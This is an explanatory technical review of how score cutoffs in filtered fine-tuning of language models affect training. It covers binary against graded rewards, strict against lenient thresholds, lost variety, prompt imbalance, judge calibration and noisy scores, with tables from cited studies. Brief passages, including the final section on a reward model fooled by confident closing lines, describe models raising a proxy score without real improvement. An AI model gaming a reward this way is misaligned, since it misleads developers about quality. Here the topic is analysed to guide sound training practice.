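All of this work concerns estimating an association, which filtered SFT doesn't do. Cohen's analysis also keeps every case and only makes the values coarser, whereas a filter deletes the low group. His 38% therefore doesn't mean that a developer who cuts at the median wastes 38% of the training data. A median split preserves the most information about the score, but it has no special merit for training, since a stricter cutoff produces a better accepted set, as the last two columns of the table show.

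Those two columns are related because the correlation between label and score equals the actual gain divided by its upper limit, which is σ · √((1−p)/p). As the cutoff rises, this limit grows, but the accepted set achieves a smaller share of it.

Iacobucci and colleagues' remedy of more data works for their problem because a larger study can measure the difference between a high group and a low group to any desired precision. It fails in fine-tuning because a larger accepted set only brings the trained model closer to its target. With the cutoff at 4, that target contains two responses rated 4 for every one rated 5, however many responses the developer collects.

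The medical statisticians Royston and Altman warn against choosing the cutoff that gives the best result in the data at hand, because that result is then seriously biased. A developer who fine-tunes at five cutoffs and reports the highest of the five benchmark scores has a similar problem, and needs a fresh set of tasks to measure how good the chosen cutoff is.

### When a label is enough

A pass-or-fail label loses nothing if the outcome has only two values. When a developer cares only about the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, an answer that matches the known one cannot earn a higher grade. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, accepts binary rewards for tasks that are genuinely pass-or-fail, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. It prefers graded rewards for other tasks, but warns that if a score only approximates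 the goal, a model can raise its score without getting better. Word overlap with a reference answer is one such score. A cutoff on it stops rewarding overlap beyond the passing mark, so some of the information it discards might have misled the model.

MacCallum and colleagues allow two exceptions, both of which they call rare. The first is a population that consists of two classes, with a clear dividing point on the scale. They require statistical evidence for the classes, not just a researcher's hunch. The second is a count with many observations at one extreme, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where the many zeros suggest a separate group of non-smokers. Even then, a binary label discards the difference between light and heavy smokers. Programs scored by the share of tests they pass could have a similar distribution if most of them passed either every test or none.

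Cohen argues that measurement error in a crude scale does not justify splitting it, because splitting adds a new error to the ones already there. His objection counters a more widely applicable defence of the cutoff, that ignoring the difference between the 4.1 and the 5.0 seems harmless if the same judge could easily have scored them the other way round. MacCallum and colleagues quantified the objection using reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. When they split a score with a reliability of 0.80 at the median, the resulting label had a reliability of about 0.51, measured against the original true scores.

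That result measures how well a label represents quality across a whole batch. The defence concerns only whether the scores can rank the accepted responses correctly, and the calculation supports the defence more on that question. Accepted responses have similar scores, so noise accounts for more of the differences between them. If scores and noise are normally distributed, the score explains the following share of the variation in true quality.

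| Reliability of the score | Whole batch | Among the top half | Among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 35% | 20% |

A cutoff therefore discards a good deal of useful ranking information when it is lenient and the score is reliable, but little when it is strict and the score is unreliable. Developers can roughly estimate the loss by having the judge grade the accepted responses a second time and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings bear little relation to each other, the differences in score were mostly noise. Similar rankings are less conclusive, because a judge that consistently favours long answers would also produce them.

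### The same score, graded and cut

Several recent experiments compare a model trained on a continuous score with one trained on a binary version of the same score. They use reinforcement learning, so how well their results apply to supervised fine-tuning depends on how closely their training resembles filtering examples with a cutoff.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a plain cutoff. The task was to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect box scores 1. For the binary versions, the researchers cut this score at 0.5 or 0.75 and trained with MaxRL, which maximises the log-probability of success. MaxRL's expected gradient is the average gradient of log π over the successful samples,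 which is also the gradient of filtered SFT at its first step.

For the continuous version they used their own method, TailRL, which maximises the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. With a binary score, TailRL reduces to MaxRL, so the experiment compares one cutoff with an average over all of them. For the five grades, averaging would initially give a 5 about 2.7 times the weight of a 4, whereas a cutoff of 4 weights them equally.

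The models then made one prediction for each held-out photograph. The table shows roughly what share of those predictions exceeded each of three standards.

| Score used in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Cut at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Continuous | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each binary model did as well as the continuous one up to its own cutoff and worse above it. More samples per photograph didn't close the gap, as one would expect if the cutoff had removed the information from the score itself. A cutoff of 0.5 gave a nearly perfect box the same score as a barely acceptable one, and the model trained with it almost never produced a nearly perfect box.

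The direction of this result should hold for filtered SFT, but the size may not. MaxRL draws fresh samples from the model as it trains, while a single round of SFT learns from the starting model's samples and tends to keep their proportions of good and excellent responses. In practice MaxRL also subtracts the average weight within each group, which makes failed samples slightly less likely, whereas in SFT they have no effect. The scores were also exact because every photograph had a true box, so there was none of the noise that might justify a cutoff elsewhere.

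Lu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *OmniQuality-R*, argue for a continuous reward in a different setting. Their model looks at an image and predicts the score people gave it. Earlier methods paid a reward of 1 if the prediction fell within a fixed margin of the human score and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues replaced this with

R = exp(−(ŝ − s*)² / 2σ²)

where ŝ is the predicted score, s* is the human score and σ, set to 0.8, controls how fast the reward falls. A perfect prediction earns 1, an error of 0.8 earns 0.61 and an error of 1.6 earns 0.14. The correlation between predicted and human scores rose on all three of their main datasets: from 0.737 to 0.763 for the beauty of photographs, from 0.911 to 0.937 for technical quality, and from 0.689 to 0.764 for how well a generated image matched its prompt.

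This is good evidence about training a model to predict a number, but weaker evidence about filtering responses. The threshold in *OmniQuality-R* applies to the size of a prediction error, and the final test measures the same closeness that the threshold discards. A model that writes essays or code has no target number to get closer to. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on filtered examples before the reinforcement learning, but they kept that stage the same in both versions, so their comparison doesn't show whether grades would have helped in the SFT stage.

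*T2I-Eval-R1* (2025), which also trains a model to evaluate generated images, found that a binary reward hurt results more when the original scale was finer. Results fell noticeably when the model scored single images on a continuous scale, but less when it compared two images and had only three possible verdicts. Three verdicts carry at most 1.58 bits, so a right-or-wrong reward had less information to discard.

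*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found almost no average advantage from a graded reward when training a small model to decide when to use tools. One version earned a reward only for an exact match with the reference answer, while the other earned partial credit for overlapping words. Across five benchmarks, the binary reward averaged 48.0 and the graded one 48.2. The graded version gained 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 1.8 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, so it must have lost about two points on the other three combined. All five benchmarks were scored by exact match, so the binary reward already matched what they measured.

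*R3S* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. It trained a model to translate mathematics problems and checked each translation by having a model try to solve it. The binary reward was 1 if at least one attempt succeeded. The graded alternative gave full reward only if the success rate came within 20 percentage points of the rate for the English original, and half reward for any lower rate above zero. Average accuracy on problems in languages other than English was 47.4% with the binary reward and 46.8% with the graded one. The paper attributes this to the binary reward being more robust when the checker makes only a few attempts.

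Some arithmetic makes that explanation plausible. Suppose the checker makes four attempts, the original problem has a success rate of 50%, and a perfect translation has the same rate. The translation will have one success or none 31% of the time by chance, and will then receive less than the full graded reward. It fails the binary check only when all four attempts fail, which happens 6% of the time. But a difference of 0.6 points on one small model could also be due to chance, as could the 0.2 points in *Knowing When to Ask*.

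## Strict and lenient cutoffs: quality against quantity and variety

If samples were unlimited and scores accurate, a developer could set the cutoff as high as any response can reach, because each increase would raise the trained model's mean score. But real pools are finite, so a stricter cutoff leaves fewer and often more similar examples, and the model overfits by learning their accidental features along with their quality. The best cutoff therefore usually lies between keeping everything and keeping almost nothing.

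### A worked illustration

A made-up formula shows how the turning point arises. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and

net gain = selection gain − 10/√K

The selection gain is the rise in the accepted mean, in standard deviations, and K is the number of responses kept. The last term represents the harm from a small training set. It has a square root because sampling errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, but the 10 is arbitrary. The table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict the results of any real model.

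| Fraction kept | Kept from 1,000 | Net gain | Kept from 10,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | −0.32 | 10,000 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.35 | 5,000 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.69 | 2,000 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.76 | 1,000 | 1.44 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.65 | 500 | 1.62 |
| 1% | 10 | −0.50 | 100 | 1.67 |

With 1,000 samples, keeping 10% gives the best result in the table, and keeping 1% is worse than not filtering at all. With 10,000 samples, keeping 1% beats keeping 10%.

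Raising the cutoff slightly removes the responses that only just passed. This helps more when those responses are far below the accepted mean, and hurts more when few responses remain. Setting the derivative of the net gain to zero shows that the two effects balance when the accepted mean is 5/√K above the cutoff, where K is the number of responses kept. With half of 1,000 samples kept, the accepted mean is 0.80 above the cutoff and 5/√K is only 0.22, so the developer should tighten the cutoff. With 1% kept, the accepted mean is 0.34 above the cutoff and 5/√K is 1.58, so the developer should loosen it.

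A cutoff tuned on one pool is therefore wrong for a pool of a different size. Keeping the top 10% works best for 1,000 samples, with a net gain of 0.76. On 10,000 samples, the same cutoff gives 1.44, while keeping about 2% gives 1.71. Keeping 2% of the smaller pool would leave only 20 responses and a net gain of 0.18. The best cutoff also depends on how many examples the task requires, which the 10 in the formula represents. Halving that number has the same effect on the best cutoff as collecting four times as many samples.

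### The cost of a smaller set

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of quantity while holding quality roughly constant. Their data came from four commercial tasks. An evaluator had sent each draft back for revision until it passed, so the researchers could change the number of examples without changing the standard.

Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters each trained for one pass over the data. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task. These reductions were nearly the same for all three models, so how much a small set raised the loss depended mostly on the task.

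Extra passes over the same examples didn't make up for a small set. With 5,000 examples, the held-out loss reached its minimum after about two passes and then rose in every run. Replacing the repeated examples with new ones, up to 10,000, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

The judged quality of the answers, however, held steady or rose through eight passes, while general instruction-following often declined. On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions that a program can check, one model's score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Overfitting to a small accepted set can therefore do damage that the task's own evaluation doesn't reveal. When cutoffs are compared at a fixed number of training steps, the strictest is the most prone to this problem, because it accepts the fewest examples and the model repeats them most often.

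### Keeping the top X% of recorded attempts

Researchers tested quantile cutoffs earlier in offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns to control a robot or play a game only from recorded attempts. The counterpart to SFT in that field is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate the recorded actions.

*Decision Transformer* (2021) ranked recorded attempts by total reward and trained models to imitate the top 10%, 25% or 40%, or all of them. For the simulated robots, "medium" data came from a single controller of moderate skill, and "medium-replay" data came from all the attempts a controller made while learning. The table gives the average score across four robots for each kind of data, where 100 is expert performance, and separate scores for two Atari games, where 100 is a professional player's score.

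| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, medium | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Robots, medium-replay | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

On the medium data, the cutoff made almost no difference, probably because attempts by one controller vary little in quality, which limits the possible gain. On data from a learner's history, which contains both clumsy early attempts and skilled later ones, the strictest cutoff nearly tripled the score obtained with all the data.

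The Atari results show the opposite. *Decision Transformer* attributes them to scarce data, because the experiment used only 1% of the recorded play, or 500,000 steps. But the medium-replay sets had at most about 400,000 steps, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Learning from screen images probably takes more examples than learning from a robot's position and speed, which would mean a larger penalty in the formula.

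None of these comparisons held dataset size fixed. The top 10% of the Pong data had a tenth as many steps as the full set, so each row shows the combined effect of quality and quantity. Finding the best fraction required testing the trained controllers in the environment, so *Decision Transformer* calls the method unrealistic for offline use.

A very strict filter worked well on a simpler problem in the same paper. An agent moved at random through three rooms and succeeded only if it picked up a key in the first and reached a door in the last. Roughly 31 in 1,000 random attempts succeed. With 1,000 attempts, a model trained only on the successes reached the door 69.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a model trained on every attempt. With 10,000, the figures were 95.1% and 1.6%.

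In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) applied a single cutoff at the top 10% to the robot data. Filtering raised the average score from 53.9 to 60.8 on medium data, from 14.6 to 69.4 on medium-replay data, and from 47.7 to 104.6 on a mixture of medium and expert attempts. The filtered score was 3 points lower on one of the nine datasets, well within the variation between runs. The gains were again largest where the attempts varied most in quality.

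*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) gives a condition under which cloning the top fraction should work. The recorded behaviour must have at least some minimum chance of reaching a top-fraction score from every situation. For language models, the corresponding requirement is that every kind of prompt contributes accepted responses. With four samples per prompt, an easy prompt whose responses pass half the time has a 94% chance of contributing at least one accepted response, while a hard prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 19% chance. If a stricter cutoff lowers those pass rates to 20% and 1%, the chances fall to 59% and 4%, so almost all hard prompts drop out of the training set.

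### Selecting instruction data

For language models, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested cutoffs on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT graded the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5. A cutoff of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, and a cutoff of 4.0 kept about 39,000, roughly four times as many. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open model, for the same number of passes over each set.

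With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the 9,229 examples beat the one trained on the full data on all four test sets. People comparing larger versions of the two models preferred the filtered one on 63 of 160 questions and the unfiltered one on 33, with 64 ties. The model trained with a cutoff of 4.0 beat the unfiltered one on only two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two.

Those results mix quality with quantity, but two further experiments separate them. One compared the filtered set with a random set of the same size. Training on the filtered set gave higher scores on all four benchmarks for both model sizes, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The other held the cutoff at 4.5 and trained on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 accepted examples. All 9,229 gave the best result on every test set, and about 6,000 were enough to match the unfiltered model. Quality and quantity therefore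 each helped when the other was held fixed. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of moving the cutoff from 4.0 to 4.5, which they could have done by also training on 9,229 random examples from the 39,000.

However, filtering lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, from 40.9 with all the data to 38.8 with the filtered set.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the judge's grades explained the improvement. Using Alpaca and two other instruction datasets, he fine-tuned models on the highest-graded examples, on an equal number of random examples, and on an equal number of examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 then compared the models. In the table, a score of 1 means equal wins and losses, and 2 would mean winning every comparison.

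| Dataset and number kept | Highest-graded against all data | Highest-graded against random | Longest against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

Selecting responses by the judge's grades beat random selection in four of the five cases, but selecting the longest responses beat random selection by a wider margin in all five. This may be because GPT-4, which compared the models' answers, favours long ones. Shen inspected 50 of the wins for the longest-response model and found four in which GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. When he told GPT-4 to ignore length, its verdicts matched the original ones 94% of the time.

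Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, is the clearest case here of a cutoff that is too strict. Training on the 1,000 highest-graded examples gave worse results than training on the full set, while training on the top 3,000 gave better results. Lack of data was only part of the problem, because the top 1,000 also did slightly worse than 1,000 random examples.

### Flat curves and gentle peaks

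Moving the cutoff sometimes changes very little. In *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write search queries that find the right software tools for a request. The model wrote 24 drafts for each request, and each draft's reward depended on how high the right tools ranked in the search results. Kachuee and colleagues kept the best draft for each request if its reward was at least a set minimum, fine-tuned the model on the drafts they kept, and repeated the process for five rounds.

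With a minimum reward of 0.05, the share of relevant tools among the first five results was 85.3% for tools in the training data and 78.5% for new ones. The table shows how other minimums changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Minimum reward | Tools in the training data | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.01 |

Kachuee and colleagues warn that their method "can be particularly sensitive to filter settings", but these results changed little with the minimum reward, probably because the method selects the best of 24 drafts before applying the cutoff. If one draft in ten reaches the minimum and the drafts are independent, the best of 24 falls short only 8% of the time, so the cutoff removes few examples. Keeping two drafts per request instead of one had a larger effect, lowering the result for new tools by 1.43 points. The experiment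 didn't hold the size of the training set fixed, and the paper reports no margins of error.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* reports that training on the 57.1% of samples that passed a lenient cutoff brought no improvement over the baseline model on three of four benchmarks. This happened even though the quality scores formed two clusters with the cutoff between them, which resembles the two-class case in which MacCallum and colleagues accept a binary label. The experiment tried only one cutoff, so a stricter one might have done better.

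*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the best results at middle thresholds, though its threshold separates hard instructions from easy ones and doesn't grade responses. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the average score rose from 26.5 at a threshold of 0 to 32.0 at 1.0, then slipped to 31.3 at 2.0. Scores on the other two tests peaked at 1.0 and 1.5. The paper attributes the decline at higher thresholds to less variety among the hard instructions. Setting the threshold too low lowered scores far more than setting it too high, the reverse of the pattern in the 1,000-sample illustration.

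Training a model at every possible cutoff is expensive. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, propose a measure that a developer can calculate before training, if the correct answers are known. For each prompt, it is

balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

where n is the number of responses kept, n′ is the number of different correct responses among them, and n* is the number of correct responses the developer wants per prompt. The first factor penalises having too few correct examples, and the second penalises wrong ones.

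In the mathematics experiments, n* was 6. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and 16 are correct and different from one another. Keeping two correct solutions gives a balance score of 0.33. Keeping eight solutions, six of them correct, gives 0.75, and keeping all 64 gives 0.25.

Zeng and colleagues used the measure to reset the cutoff before each of nine rounds of training. Compared with a fixed cutoff, this raised accuracy from 46.8% to 49.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 23.2% to 24.6% on the harder MATH set. Adjusting only the sampling temperature raised accuracy more, to 53.1% and 25.0%. (ReST instead raises its cutoff on a schedule.)

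### Loss of variety

Two accepted sets of the same size and mean score can differ in variety. Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is almost 100%.

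In theory, a plain cutoff keeps the relative frequencies of the accepted responses unchanged, but a small sample may distort them. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time. The chance that the rare method never appears is 37% in 100 attempts and 82% in 20. If it never appears, the model trains only on the common method. If the rare method earns a 4 and the common one a 5, a cutoff of 5 removes the rare method however many samples the developer collects.

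Zeng and colleagues found that solutions became less varied when they kept only those with correct answers. After nine rounds, pass@1 on MATH was higher than after ordinary SFT on the original solutions (23.0% versus 17.0%), but pass@32 was lower (57.2% versus 60.8%). The share of distinct equations among the model's correct solutions also fell sharply during training. However, pass@32 barely changed on GSM8K, and it rose from 43.5% to 45.8% on a set of programming problems.

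When Zeng and colleagues added a reward model that scores each step of a solution, pass@32 on MATH was 62.6%. They suggest that the finer scores select good reasoning and so preserve variety. But the combined filter is also more lenient than the check on answers alone, which might be enough to explain the greater variety. A solution's total score is its step score, between −1 and 1, plus 1 if its answer is correct, and the cutoff is 0. Practically every correct solution still passes, and so do wrong ones with a positive step score.

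Developers can also select for variety directly. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) trained a model on several solutions to each problem, chosen because their reasoning differed. The gains peaked at three solutions per problem and declined with more, which the paper describes as a trade-off between variety within a problem and the number of problems covered. The model's solutions became more varied on problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but on problems it solved 13 or more times, they became less varied than those of a model trained on one solution per problem.

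In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) record each example's loss under the starting model, then leave out of each training batch the examples whose loss has fallen the most since then. The method uses no quality score, so its results can't show where to put a score cutoff. They are still relevant to variety after a cutoff, because the theoretical analysis uses the same target distribution as a plain cutoff. Malladi and colleagues point out that standard SFT can replace the starting model's proportions with the chance frequencies of a finite sample. Stopping early on examples the model has already learned preserves more of those proportions.

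On one set of programming problems, TailSFT raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8% but lowered pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4%. On one set of mathematics problems, pass@16 barely changed, at 32.6% compared with 32.8%. Ordinary SFT can therefore remove some variety even when no score filter has narrowed the data, and a small accepted set is likely to remove more.

A narrow accepted set can also change how a model behaves. In *CacheRL* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, GPT-5 graded 1,527 attempts, and 673 scored at least 3 out of 5. Training on those 673 alone lowered the agent's tool-call rate from 83% to 52%. The accepted attempts averaged 1.5 tool calls, versus 8.1 in the original training data. The judge's cutoff may not have caused this, because the attempts came from data already limited to five calls or fewer. Adding the 673 attempts to the 3,689 original examples restored the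 variety in tool use and raised the agent's validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607.

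## What else decides which samples pass

A response can reach the cutoff because its prompt is easy, the judge is lenient, its score is wrong, or a risky choice happened to work. Each of these affects what the model learns, even though none reflects the response's quality.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

If a developer draws the same number of responses to every prompt and applies one absolute cutoff, each prompt's expected share of the training data is proportional to its acceptance rate:

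share of prompt x = p(x) / Σ p(x′)

where p(x) is the fraction of responses to x that pass, and the sum runs over all prompts. Two prompts whose responses pass 90% and 10% of the time therefore enter the training set at 9 to 1. With eight samples each, the easy prompt contributes 7.2 responses on average and the hard one 0.8. The hard prompt is missing altogether 43% of the time, which is the chance that all eight of its responses fail (0.9⁸).

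This imbalance can do harm because a real model has one set of weights for all prompts and a limited number of training steps. If easy prompts call for short answers and hard ones for long derivations, a training set made up mostly of easy prompts may teach the model to answer everything briefly. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the imbalance would do no harm, because a prompt's share of the data doesn't change its target distribution.

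Raising the cutoff makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the scores for an easy prompt and a hard prompt are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the easy prompt's mean is 1 point higher. The table lists cutoffs relative to the midpoint between the two means.

| Cutoff | Easy prompt passes | Hard prompt passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 31% | 6.7% | 4.6 to 1 |
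| 2 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 10.8 to 1 |

The gap between the prompts never changes, but the easy one's advantage grows almost fivefold as the cutoff rises.

Differences between prompts can also make a filter look more useful than it is. Suppose every response to one prompt scores 4 and every response to another scores 2. A cutoff of 3 raises the mean score from 3 to 4, but only by removing the second prompt. The accepted responses are all the ones the model wrote for the first prompt, so training on them should not improve its responses to either prompt. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the gain.

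### Choosing within prompts or across the pool

In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, selecting the best response to each prompt gives a different set from selecting the five best responses overall. The first method selects responses that scored 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The second drops the fifth prompt's best response, which scored 0.6, and adds a second response to the third prompt, which scored 0.7.

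| Selection | Mean score | Gain over all 20 responses | Gain over each prompt's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Best five overall | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.245 |

Pooled selection has the higher mean score, but only because it leaves out a prompt with low scores. Its choices are slightly worse compared with what the model usually writes for the same prompts.

Selecting within each prompt has a different drawback, because it always keeps at least one answer, however low its grade. If the best of eight answers to a hard question scores 2 out of 5, the model still trains on it. Whether that is better than dropping the question depends on why the score is low. If the judge grades every answer to that question harshly, the best one may be worth imitating, but if the model can't answer the question, the best one may only be the most plausible of eight wrong answers.

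A common compromise is to require a minimum score and keep at most one response per prompt. In the 90% and 10% example, the easy prompt then almost always contributes a response, and the hard prompt does so 57% of the time. The imbalance falls from 9:1 to about 1.8:1. With 32 samples instead of eight, the hard prompt contributes a response 97% of the time, so more sampling can recover most of the lost coverage.

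Lambert recommends comparing each selection rule with a random control: the best response to each prompt against a random one, and the best responses in the pool against a random draw from the pool. If selection doesn't beat its control, the reward model isn't adding anything useful on those prompts. For pooled selection, however, this comparison mixes the effect of choosing responses with the effect of changing the mix of prompts, because the highest scores come disproportionately from easy prompts while a random draw leaves the mix roughly even. A control that draws random responses from the same prompts, in the same numbers, would isolate the effect of choosing responses. *GraphForge* used this kind of control for its 462 office tasks.

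### Long lists and short lists

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how acceptance varied with difficulty in a real pipeline for recommending short videos. A model receives a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, all written as short codes, then writes a rationale and ranks the ten most relevant candidates. Each list contains exactly one video that the user is known to have liked, forwarded or watched for a long time.

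The starting models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, had already been through SFT on rationales written by a larger model. Tang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts. For each prompt, they kept the first response that was in a valid format, ranked the right video first and didn't just copy the input order. About a third of the prompts contributed a response, but the rate depended heavily on the length of the list.

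| Videos in the list | Share of all prompts | Prompts kept, 1.7B | Prompts kept, 8B | Share of the 8B training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 62.1% | 54.3% | 16% |
| 20 | 15% | 41.2% | 39.1% | 19% |
| 30 | 41% | 33.6% | 34.3% | 44% |
| 50 | 19% | 22.9% | 23.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 15% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 7% |

Lists of 100 were initially more common than lists of 10 but were less than half as common in the 8B model's training set, even though each prompt could contribute only one response.

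Tang and colleagues then tested the models on 400 new users with lists of 30 videos. Their measure, NDCG@5, is 1 if the right video comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.39 if it comes fifth and 0 if it comes any lower. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses lowered the 8B model's average from 0.237 to 0.211 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.047 to −0.005). The 1.7B model's average barely changed, from 0.225 to 0.223. On the separate users used to choose a checkpoint, the filtered 8B model had done better than its starting point, so without a fresh test set the filter would have appeared to help.

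The loss of long lists probably doesn't explain the 8B result. The test used lists of 30, and the share of lists that length in the training data rose from 41% to 44%. The smaller model's training data lost long lists to a similar extent, without a measurable drop. The filter may still have removed the harder users within each list length, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

The pass rule may also be a cause, since it treats a ranking that puts the right video second the same as one that omits it. Tang and colleagues also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. It reached 0.232 with a reward for first place alone and 0.277 with a reward graded by position. For the 1.7B model, the two rewards gave almost identical results.

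### One cutoff, two judges

Which samples pass an absolute cutoff also depends on how the judge uses its scale. *Bagpiper* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that interprets and generates audio. A judge rated each synthetic training example from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including the coherence of the reasoning and its overall value for training. Tian and colleagues kept examples whose average rating was above 3. To check this cutoff, they had a second model score the same pool.

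| Judge | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.38 | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.94 | 100% |

A cutoff of 3.0 removed a quarter of the examples under Qwen3-235B and none under GPT-OSS-120B. Removing a quarter under GPT-OSS-120B would require a cutoff of about 4.75. Small changes to the cutoff also matter when scores are this close together. Raising it from 3.0 to 3.4 would leave less than a quarter of the pool under Qwen3-235B, but still more than three quarters under GPT-OSS-120B.

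A quantile cutoff at the top 75% would keep the same number of examples under either judge, but not necessarily the same examples. Tian and colleagues compared how many examples each judge kept but didn't train a model on each set, so their results can't show which judge is the better filter. They prefer Qwen3-235B because the other judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale. That concern is reasonable, but a judge with bunched scores can still rank responses usefully. If a developer replaces a judge with a newer version, the old cutoff may also select different examples, so the developer should at least check whether the acceptance rate has changed.

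Reward model scores may not be comparable across prompts. Many reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and their training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 2 points to every response to one prompt would leave that loss unchanged, but could push all of those responses over an absolute cutoff. The network's shared weights make such shifts less arbitrary in practice, but the comparisons don't ensure that a score of 3 on one prompt is equivalent to a score of 3 on another. Selecting responses by rank within each prompt avoids this problem, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

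### Errors in the score

Accepting the top 10% of normally distributed scores raises the mean score by 1.76 standard deviations, but true quality rises by less if the scores are noisy. Suppose that score and quality jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r. Responses that score s standard deviations above average are then, on average, r · s standard deviations above average in quality. Averaging over the accepted responses gives

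gain in quality = r · φ(z)/p

With a correlation of 0.7, a top-10% cutoff therefore raises quality by 0.7 × 1.76, or 1.23 standard deviations. The table gives the gain for other combinations of correlation and cutoff.

| Acceptance rate | Gain in score | Gain in quality, r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 1.87 | 1.33 |

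When score and quality have a correlation of 0.7, slightly under half of the responses in the top 10% by score are also in the top 10% by quality. The rest scored that high partly because of errors in their favour.

In this model, a stricter cutoff always improves the accepted set, because quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in score. That conclusion depends on normality, which makes very large errors extremely rare. But real judges and reward models can have consistent flaws that produce large errors on a particular kind of response.

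Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the maximum score to any response with a confident closing line. Also suppose that 2% of the starting model's responses have such a line, and that their quality is average. These responses pass every cutoff, so their share of the accepted set is 2% divided by the acceptance rate.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted responses that exploit the flaw | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
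|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.48 |
| 4% | 50% | 1.21 |
| 2% | 100% | 0 |

True quality peaks at an acceptance rate of about 9%. Below that rate, a stricter cutoff raises the average score but lowers the average true quality. Collecting more samples would help if the only problem were a small training set, but it doesn't help here because flawed responses keep the same share of the accepted set however large it gets.

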